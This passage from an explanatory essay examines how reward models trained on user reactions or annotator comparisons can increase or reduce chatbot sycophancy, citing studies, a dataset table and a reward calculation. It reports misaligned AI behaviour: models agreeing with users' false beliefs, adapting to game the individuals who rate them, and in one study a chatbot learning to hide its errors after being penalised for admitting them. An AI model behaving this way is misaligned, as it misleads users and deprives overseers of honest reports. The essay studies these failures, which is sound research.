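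$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{correct})}\; e^{\beta\,(r_{\text{agree}}-r_{\text{correct}})}$$

Here r is the learned reward, and β is how strongly training favors high rewards. If annotators prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training would agree 27% of the time afterward with β at 1, and 65% with β at 5. If annotators instead preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, the rate would fall to 3% with β at 5. The same training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on whether annotators more often prefer agreement or correction.

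Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor replies that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers generated many replies and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user believes.

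A study from Meta finds a weaker bias in the labels themselves. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human comparisons. For each, they took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more validating response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less validating one:

| Dataset | Who compared the responses | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
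|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three, the two responses most often validated the user to the same degree. Much of the preference for validation came from cases where the user was right, and agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support a simple story in which annotators generally teach models to flatter. A reward model could still learn from these labels that agreement is good in general.

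Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a false belief will tend to favour a reply that agrees with it. If so, users would be worse judges than independent annotators on questions where the users are mistaken. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own prompts, fits this. But the three datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions. And according to Williams and colleagues, the crowdworkers who produced HH-RLHF talked to the model themselves, so that dataset isn't a clear example of independent labelling.

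Some sycophancy arises without training on user feedback. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, 14 existing models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. More information about a user makes it easier to help them and to predict what they would like to hear.

### Comparing users with annotators

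| | Users' reactions | Paid comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost free once a product has users | Every label costs money |
| Realism | People judge answers to their own questions | People usually judge answers to someone else's, following guidelines |
| Coverage | Behaviour from every conversation, but ratings from few | Whatever the company selects, including rare and dangerous cases |
| Openness to gaming | The model can adapt to the individual who rates it | The model usually knows nothing about the individual, but can learn tricks that work on most annotators |

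The difference in cost affects quality because it determines how much data a company can use. Chai had 50 million partial conversations. Each tenfold increase in the data used for its reward model raised the improvement in conversation length by about 11 percentage points, with no sign of leveling off at 24 million examples. A company that pays people to rank responses typically collects tens of thousands of examples.

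More data doesn't guarantee better coverage, though. Hearts came mostly from emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and the reward model trained on them was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. It also penalized appropriate refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. A company can, by contrast, ask annotators to judge a thousand dangerous requests in a row.

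Users' reactions are much easier for a model to game than ratings from annotators who judge finished transcripts from strangers. The difference is smaller when annotators chat with the model themselves, as some of Meta's did, because their messages reveal something about them. Even then, an annotator is probably less tempted to reward the wrong answer than a user with a gambling habit is.

The best argument for user feedback is that annotators are not the users. Han and colleagues argue that standard RLHF optimizes preferences defined by researchers, while real users have goals and values that the researchers' guidelines may not anticipate. Annotators also disagree about what users would enjoy. When Nie and colleagues trained reward models on judgements of how engaging replies were, the models predicted a randomly chosen annotator's answer only about 60% of the time, hardly better than before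 training. Accuracy was 71–73% on pairs where three annotators had all agreed.

Real conversations also expose failures that a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons can miss or encourage. Meta's character chatbots often answered Hindi speakers in English, and the reward model was biased toward those replies. The team found the failures in users' live conversations, collected examples and extra comparisons with annotators' help to correct the bias, and reduced the error rate on a difficult test set from 75% to 1.5%.

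Users' complaints may be especially useful for training. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and at Chai, avoiding replies that users would ask to replace improved retention more than prolonging conversations did. But complaints can also discourage honesty. When simulated customers marked a chatbot down for admitting an error, it learned to hide later errors.

None of these studies directly compares a model trained on users' reactions with the same model trained on paid comparisons. Han and colleagues come closest, because their original model learned from annotators and the other two also learned from hearts. They judged the models mainly by hearts and by scores from the reward models used in training, so their experiment shows the trade-off between the two kinds of feedback but not which served users better.
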